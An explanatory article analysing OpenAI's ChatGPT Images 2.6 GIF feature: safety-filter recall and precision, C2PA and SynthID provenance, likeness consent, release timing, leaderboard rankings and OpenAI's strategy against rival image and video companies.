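Recall also doesn't measure how many harmful GIFs people receive. OpenAI wrote its September prompts to produce forbidden pictures, which most people don't ask for, and said the results didn't reflect how often such prompts come up in normal use.

The next table shows how much depends on the missing numbers. It uses a hypothetical example of a million GIF requests, in which the checks wrongly block one in every thousand harmless GIFs.

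| | If 100 requests would break the rules | If 10,000 would |
|---|---|---|
| Violating GIFs caught | 78 | 7,770 |
| Violating GIFs missed | 22 | 2,230 |
| Harmless GIFs wrongly blocked | 1,000 | 990 |
| Share of blocked GIFs that broke the rules | 7% | 89% |

The filter catches 77.7 per cent of harmful GIFs (its recall) in both columns, but a hundred times as many get through in the second. The bottom row shows its precision, the share of the GIFs it blocks that are harmful. In the first column, 93 per cent of the people whose GIFs ChatGPT blocks have done nothing wrong, even though the filter wrongly blocks only one harmless GIF in a thousand.

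OpenAI could raise recall by blocking more doubtful cases, but it would then also block more harmless slapstick and beach holiday photos. Whether 77.7 per cent recall is a reasonable compromise depends on the false alarms and on what harmful content gets through, and recall measures neither. For its child-abuse classifier, OpenAI explained how to interpret precision in live use. A similar explanation for GIFs would be more useful than a more precise recall figure.

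### C2PA metadata and SynthID

A GIF can follow all of OpenAI's rules and still mislead someone who takes it for a real recording. OpenAI uses provenance marks to help people check where an image came from. In September it listed two for ChatGPT's images, C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark.

C2PA is a standard named after the industry group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The software that makes a picture attaches a cryptographically signed record of where the picture came from. A website or app that supports C2PA can read the record and show the viewer that ChatGPT made the picture. If someone alters the picture without updating the record, the signature no longer matches.

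SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, slightly changes a picture's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but detection software can find. OpenAI added it to pictures from ChatGPT, Codex and the API to make provenance "more resilient", but conceded that no single method solves the problem.

The C2PA standard allows a GIF file to carry a record, and a GIF sent as an email attachment normally arrives with its metadata intact. But many social networks and messaging apps convert GIFs to video, because video files are much smaller, and build a new file from the frames. The new file won't have a C2PA record unless the service copies the original or adds a new one. The person who posts the GIF may not realize the record is missing.

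SynthID has a better chance of surviving because it is embedded in the frames themselves. Google DeepMind designed it to withstand ordinary compression, cropping and colour changes. GIFs are a difficult case, though, because software has to reduce each frame to 256 colours, often by scattering dots of different colours to imitate the missing shades. A social network may then shrink and compress the result again. If every frame has a watermark, though, a detector has several chances to find one. No one appears to have published a test on ChatGPT's GIFs, so it isn't clear how often the watermark survives.

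Digital Matters advises organizations to keep provenance labels intact when they publish pictures from Images 2.6. This is sensible for a charity or a university, which can upload the original file to its own website, but it doesn't help much in a group chat, where a GIF may have passed through several apps before it arrives.

A provenance mark is therefore better at showing that a GIF is artificial than that it is real. If a detector finds SynthID in the clip of the mayor and her envelope, a journalist has good reason to think that AI made it. If the detector finds nothing, the clip might be genuine, come from a tool that adds no mark, or have lost its mark since it was made.

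### Photos of real people

At launch, the Sora app's videos also had a visible watermark that moved around the picture, so viewers could recognize a Sora clip without special software. C2PA and SynthID are both invisible, so someone who receives a ChatGPT GIF has to suspect it is AI-generated before checking.

OpenAI was also stricter about uploads when it launched Sora 2. It restricted all video uploads and uploads of images showing a photorealistic person, and set especially strict limits on content involving minors. People who wanted to appear in a video used Cameo instead.

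A user can upload a photo and ask ChatGPT to animate it. 송 notes that ChatGPT won't edit an uploaded GIF, so users can't directly alter an existing clip of a person. But this looks more like a missing function than a rule about consent.

The difference between the products makes some sense. OpenAI set stricter policies for video than for images because video adds realism, movement and sound, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. A GIF moves but has no sound, and is usually less realistic than video. But it can still show a person doing something embarrassing that they never did, and some of the complaints about likenesses that Sora drew before it closed were not about voices.

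In September OpenAI said that more realistic pictures could allow more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual ones, and that such images violated its policies. The policies in force when GIFs launched also forbade using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. OpenAI updated the policies on 20 November, and its *Usage policies* (2026) warns that people who break or circumvent the rules may lose access to its products.

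However, consent is hard to enforce from a photo. If someone asks ChatGPT to make a colleague dance for her birthday card, the picture and the prompt are the same whether she agreed or not. With Cameo, OpenAI could check a recording against the person making it and look up the permissions that person had set, but with a GIF made from a photo it mostly has to trust the user.

Consent matters more when reference images are saved, and Digital Matters recommends that employers set a consent rule before anyone saves a staff photo. The rule should probably cover animation explicitly, since an employee who agreed to a portrait on the company website may not have agreed to be shown dancing.

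ChatGPT also doesn't appear to have alerts about likenesses like those in the Sora app, so the colleague may learn about the GIF of her only when somebody sends it to her.

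## Why did Images 2.6 follow Images 2.5 after only two months?

The most likely reason is that Images 2.6 was a smaller update. It added GIFs and some useful tools for developers, but its still pictures were about as good as those from Images 2.5. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained the timing, so we can only infer the reason from what changed between versions and what competitors were doing.

### The 2026 releases

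OpenAI released three versions of its image system in 2026. The last gap between releases was less than half as long as either of the two before it.

| | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 | Images 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 21 April | 8 September | 4 November |
| Days since the previous version | 126 | 140 | 57 |
| Main additions in ChatGPT | Planning before drawing, web search | Sketch, templates, steadier edits | GIFs, saved references |
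| Main additions for developers | Access to the new model | A choice between Flare and Sunburst | SVG export, markup editing, complexity setting |

9to5Mac (2026) covered the April livestream and thought OpenAI was concentrating on text within pictures, a weak point of earlier versions. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) adds that the new model was better at lettering in Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. The larger change was a thinking mode. According to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, the model first works out how to structure the task and looks up any current information it needs. For a poster of this week's films at a local cinema, it could find the listings and decide where each title should go before drawing, then check the result.

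Images 2.5 gave people more control over the picture. Besides Sketch, it had templates for common formats such as posters and merchandise. Users could also share a picture with its prompt, so friends could try the same idea on their own photos. OpenAI's example was a portrait of the user in the 1980s, with neon lights and a boombox. OpenAI also said picture quality no longer worsened after repeated edits.

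Willison (2026) tried the new version on the day it came out. He gave Sunburst a line chart and asked it to "add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully". It added a raccoon in glasses and a lab coat in front of the chart, with a stack of books on the desk.

The additions in Images 2.6 include markup editing, which lets a developer mark where in a picture an object, such as a raccoon, should go. They also include SVG export, which is useful for images such as a logo that has to stay sharp on both a pen and the side of a lorry.

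The complexity setting lets developers reduce the planning that OpenAI promoted in April. It has three levels and no separate fee, and both models use the highest level by default. OpenAI says lower levels can suit small edits, such as changing a sign, because more planning can take longer and introduce unwanted changes. A crowded infographic is more likely to need the highest level, since the labels have to fit and the arrows point to the right things.

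### How much faster is it?

OpenAI worded its speed claims for the last two releases differently. It said Images 2.5 had reduced waiting time "by up to 50%" compared with 2.0, and in November it said Images 2.6 was "50% faster than before".

If a picture took 60 seconds on Images 2.0, Images 2.5 would make it in 30 at best. Images 2.6 would then take 15 seconds if "50% faster" means half the time, or 20 seconds if it means one and a half times the speed (30 ÷ 1.5).

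"Up to" also means that the reduction may be smaller for some pictures. If Images 2.5 cut a 60-second wait by only 20 per cent, the picture would take 48 seconds, and then 24 or 32 seconds on Images 2.6.

Independent testing supports the September claim. 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts at the same price* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that 2.5 took less than half as long as 2.0. For Images 2.6, ITBear's *OpenAI发布 GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst 与 Flare，图像生成延迟低至 5 秒* (2026) reports more than double the speed of 2.5, citing OpenAI and testing platforms. Together, these gains would cut the time for the 60-second picture to under 15 seconds. However, ITBear's figure is for the new models on a medium setting, and the article doesn't say which setting of 2.5 they were compared with.

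Multiplying OpenAI's speed claims together gives too short a time for a typical picture, because each "up to" describes a best case and planning in Images 2.0 probably added some time back. Pictures from GPT-4o often took up to a minute in March 2025, and OpenAI said the December version was up to four times faster, which would make 15 seconds. Applying the two 2026 claims as well would bring a typical picture down to four or five seconds, less than the six seconds OpenAI gives as the fastest time for a low-quality picture from Flare.

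### Four billion images at the same token price

OpenAI reported more than 3 billion images a week in September and 4 billion in November, a rise of up to a third in 57 days. The November figure explicitly includes Codex, while the September announcement mentioned only ChatGPT Images and the API, so a small part of the increase could come from a change in what OpenAI counted.

The price per token hasn't changed since April. Grida's *GPT Image 2.5* lists the same rates for the April model and both September models. TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026) gives those rates for Images 2.6 too, so Sunburst costs no more per token than Flare. The discounts for cached input, which is material the system has recently processed, are also the same.

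The price a developer pays for a picture also depends on how many tokens it uses. Segmind found that Images 2.5 had cut token use to about a quarter, but this may not mean a large price cut. A post in *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, said that the cheapest and most expensive settings used as many tokens on 2.5 as on 2.0, according to OpenAI's price calculator. OpenAI had spread the same range over five quality levels instead of three, so "max" on 2.5 corresponded to "high" on 2.0.

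Some of the saving may therefore come from the new labels. A developer who left the setting at "high" moved from the top of the old range to the middle of the new one. The saving is still real if the new "high" looks as good as the old one. OpenAI's descriptions of Flare's quality differ slightly. In its September announcement, OpenAI said Flare made better pictures than the April model, while its *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* calls Flare's quality comparable and reserves "higher" for Sunburst.

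### OpenAI against Google, Microsoft and others

The best-known ranking of image models comes from Arena, a website where people compare pictures from unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, also used in chess. A model rated d points above another should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, which is 50 per cent when the ratings are equal and 64 per cent with a lead of 100 points.

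Google and OpenAI had been close for most of 2026 until April, when OpenAI's Images 2.0 took first place on the leaderboard, 242 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2. The Next Web called it the largest lead in the leaderboard's history. Under the leaderboard's scoring formula, a lead of that size means people would prefer OpenAI's picture to Google's about 80 per cent of the time.

That lead didn't last. Microsoft took third place on Arena in May with MAI-Image-2.5 (Microsoft AI, *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena*, 2026) and second in August with MAI-Image-2.6. The newer model was rated 79 points above the older one (Microsoft AI, *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*, 2026), so it should win about 61 per cent of contests between them.

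OpenAI then pulled ahead again. In September, Images 2.5 took the top two places on a separate leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis. When Images 2.6 came out, OpenAI held the top five places in Arena's ranking for making pictures, ahead of Google and Microsoft. Sunburst 2.6 was second with 1,409 points and Flare 2.6 was fourth with 1,384. In the ranking for editing pictures, they were third and fifth.

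Sunburst 2.6 also ranked first for cartoons, anime and fantasy. This agrees with what reporters found when they tried GIFs, though Arena's voters judged still pictures.

Elo ratings are relative and shift as stronger models join and people cast more votes, so Images 2.0's 1,512 points in April don't mean it was better than Sunburst 2.6.

The clearest comparison between 2.5 and 2.6 comes from the art category. On 29 November, Arena (2026) rated Sunburst 2.5 at 1,422 and Sunburst 2.6 at 1,418. A four-point difference means the older model should win 50.6 per cent of the time. Arena lists the newer model at a "Medium" setting, so it might do better at a higher one.

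Chinese companies are further back. In the last full week of November, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's image ranking in 11th place with 1,296 points, the best position of any Chinese model, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). If Sunburst 2.6 was still near its launch rating, Seedream should win about a third of contests against it. In the art category, Arena puts the leading open model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, at 86 per cent of the top score. That is a deficit of about 200 points, so the model should win only one contest in four against the leader.

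One Chinese company does better in another ranking, Design Arena. EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings* (2026) reports that SenseTime's model came sixth there for both making and editing pictures, behind several OpenAI models.

These votes measure which picture people like, but professionals often have other needs, such as speed. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes tests in which 13 production professionals rated the April version of OpenAI's model highly for precise commercial work but found it slower than its rivals. They thought Google's Nano Banana 2 was good for quick revisions and FLUX.2 Klein for trying out rough ideas. A designer who needs twenty versions of a book cover in one morning may reasonably choose the second-best model if it is much faster.

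### What explains the short gap?

There is fairly good evidence that Images 2.6 was a smaller update. ITBear reports that its picture quality matched that of 2.5 in OpenAI's own tests, and votes in Arena's art category show the same result. OpenAI says markup editing also works with supported 2.5 models, so that feature didn't depend on a new image model. GIFs probably needed more work, but OpenAI could build on the steadier editing it already had.

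OpenAI also seems to have released Images 2.6 before every part was ready. TrustList's entry says developers could use it only through the Images API. Images 2.5 also worked through the Responses API, which lets people make and revise pictures during a conversation. The GIF tool wasn't working for everyone when OpenAI announced it. Waiting until everything was ready would have made the gap between versions longer.

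Images 2.5 may have been a modest update too. In August, Arena's users noticed an unknown model called mona-lisa-1, and some of its pictures had a SynthID watermark linked to OpenAI. Its knowledge seemed to stop in December 2025, as Images 2.0's did. ETtoday's *OpenAI神秘模型現身Arena 代號「蒙娜麗莎」疑似GPT Image 2.5新版本* (2026) relayed speculation that it was an adjusted version of the April model rather than a newly trained one. If mona-lisa-1 was Images 2.5, OpenAI had a version ready for public testing at least four weeks before the release. But if both updates were refinements of the same model, that alone can't explain why Images 2.5 took 140 days and Images 2.6 took 57.

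Faster development might help explain the difference. The chart that Willison's raccoon was studying shows how much OpenAI's researchers spent on the company's internal coding agents. The median researcher's spending was close to zero until April, around $150 a day in June and July, and about $600 a day by late August. The steepest rise came just before OpenAI released 2.5 and began the final stretch of work on 2.6. Researchers were using far more AI help, but the chart covers researchers in general and doesn't show how the image team used that help.

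The gap between releases is also a poor measure of development time, because people can work on two versions at once. OpenAI could have started on GIFs in the spring and found that they weren't ready for September.

Competition explains why OpenAI keeps releasing image models better than it explains why this one came out in November. Microsoft released its May and August models 76 days apart, so OpenAI wasn't the only company working quickly. But Microsoft's August model came out before Images 2.5, and Seedream 5.5 joined Arena's ranking several weeks after Images 2.6. OpenAI held all of the top five places on Arena, so it had no urgent need to make its pictures look better, and Images 2.6 didn't improve their look. Speed was the more obvious weakness, judging by Rebules's professionals, and both autumn releases improved it.

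There is no public evidence that developers' requests set the November date, though developers did have uses for the new tools. Markup editing and lower complexity both help with jobs such as changing the label on a bottle in an online shop's image without redrawing the bottle. In OpenAI's September announcement, Axultan Alimkulov, head of product at the AI company Higgsfield, praised Flare for understanding "what not to change". But OpenAI chose the quotation to promote its own product, and it doesn't show that he was asking for a new version.

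The growing number of images gave OpenAI its own reason to hurry. If Images 2.6 uses less compute per picture, each week of delay meant using more compute than necessary on billions of pictures, only months after OpenAI had closed Sora largely to free processors. But the shorter wait for pictures doesn't prove that they take less compute. OpenAI could instead have put more processors to work on each one, and it hasn't said which it did.

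## What do these decisions show about OpenAI's strategy?

OpenAI seems to be putting new features inside ChatGPT and choosing ones it can afford to run for a very large number of people. It hasn't explained GIFs as part of a strategy, so this is an inference from what it built and what its executives have said about other products.

These decisions have five plausible interpretations, and more than one could be right. The table lists what we would expect to see if each were right and what would count against it.

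| Reading | What we would expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI is gathering consumer features inside ChatGPT | New features appear in ChatGPT, and separate apps close or merge into it | New stand-alone consumer products |
| OpenAI offers motion only where it is cheap | Short loops with tight limits | Long clips that use a lot of compute |
| Images are becoming a work tool | Professional controls and business customers | Features that are mainly fun |
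| GIFs are meant to spread and attract users | Easy sharing, with something that leads back to ChatGPT | GIFs that circulate with no sign of their origin |
| GIFs are a step towards video in ChatGPT | Longer clips, sound or a new video model | OpenAI handing its video work to others |

### Simo on "side quests"

The week before OpenAI announced the end of Sora, reports emerged of a company-wide meeting where Fidji Simo, its CEO of applications, discussed what to cut. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were deciding which work to make a lower priority, and employees would learn within weeks which areas were affected.

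Simo also told staff that "fragmentation has been slowing us down" and making it harder to reach the quality OpenAI wanted, according to Built In's *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'*. Fragmentation is a different problem from a shortage of chips. With more chips, OpenAI could have run Sora for longer, but it would still have needed people to design, moderate and promote a second app. Axios reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI wanted to concentrate its staff as well as its computers.

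Simo said the company was "orienting aggressively" towards productive uses of AI, especially coding and business, Axios reported, citing CNBC. GIFs don't obviously fit that focus, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have treated image generation as a side project. It released Images 2.0 only four weeks after the Sora announcement and two more versions by November. Built In's list of OpenAI's side projects includes Sora, shopping, a jobs platform and an "adult mode", but not ChatGPT's image tools.

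### One app for everything

OpenAI was already putting new products inside ChatGPT before it launched the Sora app. The OpenAI researcher Will Depue explained why in an April 2025 interview about the image generator, during the Ghibli craze. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *OpenAI's Will Depue on the Ghibli explosion* (2025), a new product inside ChatGPT has users from its first day and avoids the "cold-start" problem, in which an app is dull because nobody is there yet.

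Sora had about a million users at its peak, while ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product. If 1% of ChatGPT's users made a GIF in a given week, that would be 12 million people.

By spring 2026 OpenAI wanted to bring most of its products together. *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* (Heath, 2026) describes a plan to combine Codex, ChatGPT and OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, in one desktop program. Alexander Embiricos, Codex's product lead, said the goal was "no modes", meaning that ChatGPT's users would get the new abilities without having to choose between settings for different jobs.

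Thibault Sottiaux, who had led Codex, took charge of OpenAI's core product and platform in the reorganization that followed. He told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI is betting on a super app*, that the aim was a single agent for both quick questions and long jobs, such as planning and booking a trip or building a small app to help a child learn trigonometry. Nolan lists Sora's closure as part of the same consolidation.

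OpenAI continued in this direction. At its developer conference on 29 September, it described ChatGPT as "a shared surface" for people, AI agents and other companies' apps (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). On 2 November, two days before the GIF launch, Mangalam (2026) reported in *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience* that OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT's two main tabs, one for conversation and one for longer tasks. Selected users would get the change first.

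GIFs fit this plan well, since they need no separate app. They also suit a change OpenAI announced in October, which lets its GPT-6 models answer with charts, forms and buttons. *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT to Stop Looking Like a Chatbot* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a plan for a lamb roast that came with pictures of the dishes and a button to change the number of guests. A ChatGPT that answers like this could reasonably explain a knot with a short loop of two hands tying it, though OpenAI hasn't announced anything like this.

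The main evidence against this reading is that OpenAI hasn't given up on separate consumer products. It is developing a hardware device with the designer Jony Ive, and Axios reports that the device won't ship before February 2027. According to Constantin, it is meant to counter the kind of scrolling that hooked Altman on TikTok.

A wish for one app explains why OpenAI put the GIF feature in ChatGPT, but not why the feature makes such short animations. OpenAI had also planned to put Sora's video into ChatGPT, which would have gathered its features in one place just as well, but it cancelled that plan.

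Putting everything in one app may not work. Nolan notes that super apps such as WeChat are everywhere in China, but Western companies have mostly failed to copy them, partly because people in the US and Europe are used to switching between specialized apps. GIFs are an easy addition because someone who already asks ChatGPT for birthday invitations can ask for an animated one without changing any habits.

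### Motion at a low price

OpenAI's old and new prices give a rough idea of the saving. If those 12 million people each made one ten-second clip with standard Sora 2, the clips would cost $12 million at the rate developers paid. One six-frame GIF each would cost between $300,000 and $1.8 million, depending on whether OpenAI bills the GIF as one image or six. OpenAI's own costs could be quite different, but the gap is large enough to matter for something it gives away on the Free plan.

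OpenAI had also learned that demand for a popular image feature can exceed its computing capacity. It hadn't set aside enough processors for the Ghibli craze, according to TBPN Digest, which took this as a sign that even OpenAI's own forecasters had underestimated demand. That craze involved still pictures, and similar demand for ten-second videos would have been much harder to meet.

OpenAI was probably trying to limit its spending as well as its use of chips. Nolan reports that the company halted plans for data centres in the UK and Norway, part of its Stargate building programme. A company worried only about having too few chips would be unlikely to halt plans for more data centres.

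Low compute use can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also pulled back from shopping in ChatGPT, which needed far less compute than video. OpenAI seems to require that consumer features use little compute, but to choose among the ideas that qualify for some other reason.

Axios suggested that OpenAI also closed Sora to remove a whole category of copyright and safety risk before going public. The GIF feature is evidence that this motive mattered less than cost. GIFs of real people and famous characters could lead to some of the same complaints, so a company mainly trying to avoid them would have had little reason to add the feature.

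### Pictures for paying customers

The mascots and product loops that OpenAI suggested for GIFs are marketing work. In September, it described its image API as part of products used every day by "creative, marketing, retail, and media teams", and recommended Sunburst for finished campaign material (OpenAI). The November additions for developers, such as SVG export, also suit a design department better than someone teasing a friend.

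People at OpenAI were already thinking of images as paid work in 2025. TBPN Digest says Depue judged image models by what he called the "Fiverr eval", after the website where freelancers sell services such as logo design. He asked how much of that work a model could do, and his answer that year was most of it. That seems too high, since a customer who orders a logo usually also wants advice and a chance to discuss the design.

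The best numbers for this reading were published a day apart. In the interview that ClawBeat summarized on 3 November, Fry said ChatGPT's users made 1.5 billion images a week. On 4 November, OpenAI gave a figure of 4 billion for ChatGPT, Codex and the API together. If both figures are right and cover the same weeks, ChatGPT accounts for 37.5 per cent of the images, and the rest come from Codex and other companies' software.

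That would be a surprisingly large share, but Fry's figure might be older than OpenAI's or leave out some kinds of image. Images made through the API also aren't necessarily for work, since a developer could be running an app that edits pet photos for fun. But OpenAI still charges the developer for each of those images, while a free user's image brings in no direct revenue.

GIFs fit this reading worse than any other part of Images 2.6. Their most natural use is a joke between friends, and OpenAI put them on the Free plan from the start. If it had wanted to sell animation mainly to marketers, it could have limited GIFs to the plans that businesses pay for.

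OpenAI might reply that the distinction is out of date. Sottiaux told Nolan that the company doesn't see a hard divide between consumer and business uses of the new ChatGPT. For example, a bakery owner may use the same account to make a GIF of her cat and one of a cartoon loaf for her business.

A free GIF could also earn money indirectly. In June the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was turning ChatGPT into a gateway to agents and coding tools, which bring in more revenue. "Chat is dead," a senior employee told the paper (Pearl, 2026, *‘Chat Is Dead’*). On this view, a GIF only has to give people another reason to open the app. OpenAI has also been testing ads in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT, so it could earn something from people who never pay for an agent.

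### Would GIFs bring in new users?

OpenAI had learned from the Ghibli portraits how well a picture can advertise the tool that made it. In September it built on this by letting people attach the prompt when they share an image. The Next Web's *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe’s creative studio* called this "a distribution mechanic dressed as a convenience", because the friend who receives the picture can go straight to ChatGPT and make another.

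A small increase in the share of friends who make their own portraits can greatly increase the total number made. Suppose 1,000 people each make a 1980s portrait of themselves and show it to 20 friends. If one friend in 40 makes a portrait and shows it to 20 more people, with the same result each time, each round is half the size of the last and the craze ends at about 2,000 portraits. If a ready-made prompt raises the share to one in 25, each round is 80 per cent of the last and the total reaches about 5,000.

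A downloaded GIF has no such link. In a group chat, it looks like any other GIF because its provenance marks are invisible, and the recipient may well assume it came from Giphy. If OpenAI mainly wanted GIFs to advertise ChatGPT, a small logo in the corner would have been an obvious choice, especially since it had put a moving watermark on Sora's videos. OpenAI may have left the logo out because it would have annoyed businesses that want to use the GIFs in their own marketing.

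ChatGPT also has fewer potential new users left to attract than in 2025. It gained 200 million weekly users in the two months before GIFs arrived, according to ClawBeat, so it was growing quickly without them. GIFs could still bring existing users back more often. OpenAI hasn't published how many GIFs people make or share, so it is hard to say whether the feature has spread much.

### From GIFs to video

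凤凰网 points out that Kuaishou, one of China's largest short-video platforms, began as a tool for making animated GIFs and was originally called GIF Kuaishou. People liked making GIFs, and the company turned the tool into a place to post and watch them.

Kuaishou's history suggests that GIFs appeal to people, but it is a poor guide to OpenAI's plans. Kuaishou grew by becoming a social network with a video feed, and OpenAI had just closed its own. OpenAI had also said it wouldn't support video in ChatGPT, and it was reportedly negotiating to let a start-up develop Sora.

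Video could still reach ChatGPT without OpenAI changing its mind. At the September conference, the company invited developers to "directly launch new native experiences" to its users. A video company could let people request clips in the chat and pay for the processors itself. ChatGPT's users would then have video again, but OpenAI would be distributing another company's model. That would be better evidence for the first reading, in which everything moves into ChatGPT, than for a revival of OpenAI's own video work.

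### The companies that stayed in video

The Information noted that Google and xAI continued working on video after OpenAI stopped. Both had added video generation to their chatbots in 2025, Google with its Veo model in Gemini and xAI with Grok Imagine in Grok. In China, TikTok's creator ByteDance develops a video model called Seedance, and Kuaishou has one called Kling.

In *AI: OpenAI trims AI Applications down to ‘AGI’ basics*, a newsletter commentary on the closure, Michael Parekh (2026) adds Meta, which was still running Vibes. He expected these companies to stay "for now", and said Google could because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which lower its costs.

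Most of the companies that stayed in AI video already have somewhere to use it, as Google does with YouTube. Meta, ByteDance and Kuaishou run the feeds where clips end up, and xAI's sister service X is also a social network. OpenAI had to build an audience for Sora from nothing, so it may have been right to leave even if all of these companies were right to stay.

Their staying also doesn't prove that AI video makes money. A company with a large advertising business can lose money on a product for years if it thinks the product will matter later, and it usually doesn't report that product's finances separately.

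Kling is the most useful comparison because Kuaishou has reported its sales separately. Kuaishou said Kling took in more than $20 million in December 2025, about a year and a half after launch, an annual rate of $240 million. So people were willing to pay for AI video while Sora was still running. But they were paying for a tool, which many of them used for work, whereas OpenAI had put most of its effort on Sora into a free social app.

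Sales of $240 million a year would not have covered Sora's reported loss of about $365 million a year. The comparison is loose because the two companies have different costs, but it suggests that even a fairly successful video business would have made only a modest difference to OpenAI. The company was recently valued at $730 billion, according to The Information, as quoted by Parekh.

Sales figures also don't show whether Kling is profitable. Kuaishou has reportedly considered listing Kling's shares separately, and the prospectus would normally have to give costs as well as revenue. A high share price alone would show only what investors expect from AI video, and they could be wrong.

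Even if Kling is profitable, that wouldn't show that OpenAI was wrong to close Sora, because OpenAI might earn more by using its processors for something else. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour on one processor costs $3, and OpenAI can sell that hour as video for $4 or as coding help for $6. Video then earns $1 in profit and coding earns $3. OpenAI should sell both if it has processors to spare. But when processors are short, each hour spent on video costs it $2 in lost profit, so closing a profitable product can be the right decision.

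By one measure, OpenAI had lost its lead with business customers by the time Sora's app closed. Nolan cites May figures from Ramp, which tracks corporate spending, in which 34.4 per cent of American businesses paid for Anthropic's products and 32.3 per cent for OpenAI's, the first time Anthropic had come out ahead. The figures support OpenAI's view that it had a problem, but May was too soon to tell whether dropping video would help fix it.

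The lack of video doesn't appear to have hurt ChatGPT. It grew rapidly in the autumn, when the Sora app and API had closed or were about to. It might have grown faster with video, but nobody outside OpenAI can test that.

The public may not have wanted much more AI video anyway. Parekh quotes a commentary that cites polling in which about two in three Americans disapproved of AI-generated video, and nearly three-quarters said they would rather not watch entirely synthetic creative work. Polls like these don't predict behaviour very well, because people watch plenty of things they claim to disapprove of. They are also about watching strangers' work, and someone who hates the idea of a feed full of AI clips may still laugh at an AI-generated GIF of his brother.

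On this evidence, closing the social app looks like a sound decision. Closing the API is harder to defend, because Kling's customers show that people will pay for a video tool. OpenAI's talks with the start-up suggest that OpenAI also thinks the model still has some value to professionals.

### Meitu, Canva and Adobe

OpenAI's move into GIFs and editing may matter more to companies that sell image tools than to those that make video. 凤凰网 made this argument in its technology coverage the day after the launch, with a headline about OpenAI going after the business of Meitu, a Chinese company that makes a popular photo-editing app.

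The argument is that early image models were hard to use and their pictures usually needed more work, so a start-up could rent a model, add templates, retouching and a friendlier design, and charge a subscription. OpenAI is now adding those things itself. By this reasoning, a person who already pays for ChatGPT and only wants a new background for her portrait has little reason to pay a second company.

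凤凰网 says Canva and Adobe should worry too, but that tools with a single function are in the most danger. A product that only makes posters from a list of templates is easy to replace. One that uses a shop's stock data, keeps each product's details accurate and sends the finished pictures to the right advertising system is much harder to replace, because most of its value comes from work other than making the picture.

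Meitu's results don't show any damage so far. In the first half of 2026, its revenue rose by 22.1 per cent and its net profit by 39.5 per cent. OpenAI released its much-improved Images 2.0 model in April, so it was available for the last ten weeks of that period. The second-half results will be a better test, because the first half ended before Images 2.5 and GIFs came out, and people on annual subscriptions may take months to leave.

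How much ChatGPT affects Canva depends a good deal on how often customers return to the same design. Suppose a café makes its menu in ChatGPT and the price of soup goes up the following week. The owner can ask ChatGPT for an edit and then check that nothing else has changed. In an editor such as Canva, the price is text that she can retype in a few seconds. ChatGPT's edits are more consistent than they used to be, so unwanted changes are less likely, but retyping the price is still simpler.

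Adobe has responded by working with OpenAI. The Next Web reported in September that Adobe had added the new GPT-Image-2.5 models to Firefly, its AI studio, as soon as they came out. Matt Chotin, a senior director of product at Adobe, presented Firefly as a place to use leading AI models alongside Adobe's own tools. If people choose Firefly for the tools that surround image generation, it matters less to Adobe who made the model.

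Adobe also offers more than 70 of its tools in ChatGPT, according to The Next Web. A designer can start in Firefly and use OpenAI's model, or start in ChatGPT and use Adobe's tools. The Next Web thinks the two companies are competing over where people begin their work, since people tend to stay with the product they start in. It sees Sketch, templates and comments on images as OpenAI's attempts to get people to start in ChatGPT.

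Adobe has another advantage with large companies, which worry about being sued over a picture. According to 凤凰网, Adobe trained early versions of its own Firefly models mainly on its stock library, openly licensed work and material out of copyright, and it promises to compensate some business customers if they face a claim. A customer who selects OpenAI's model inside Firefly presumably can't count on it having been trained the same way, so Adobe still has a reason to keep developing its own models.

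Smaller companies have taken different approaches. Figma Weave, a tool for reusable creative workflows, and Picsart, a photo-editing company, were among the first to use Images 2.6 in their products. Freepik, by contrast, renamed itself Magnific and is building its own creative platform, which The Next Web describes as profitable, with $230 million in recurring revenue.

OpenAI therefore both supplies these companies and competes with them. If Picsart's customers move to ChatGPT, OpenAI may gain some subscribers, but it loses the fees that Picsart paid for their images. OpenAI earns something either way, which puts Picsart in an awkward position. The Next Web advises watching whether Adobe keeps offering a choice of models, because a studio that depends on one supplier has much less power to bargain with it.
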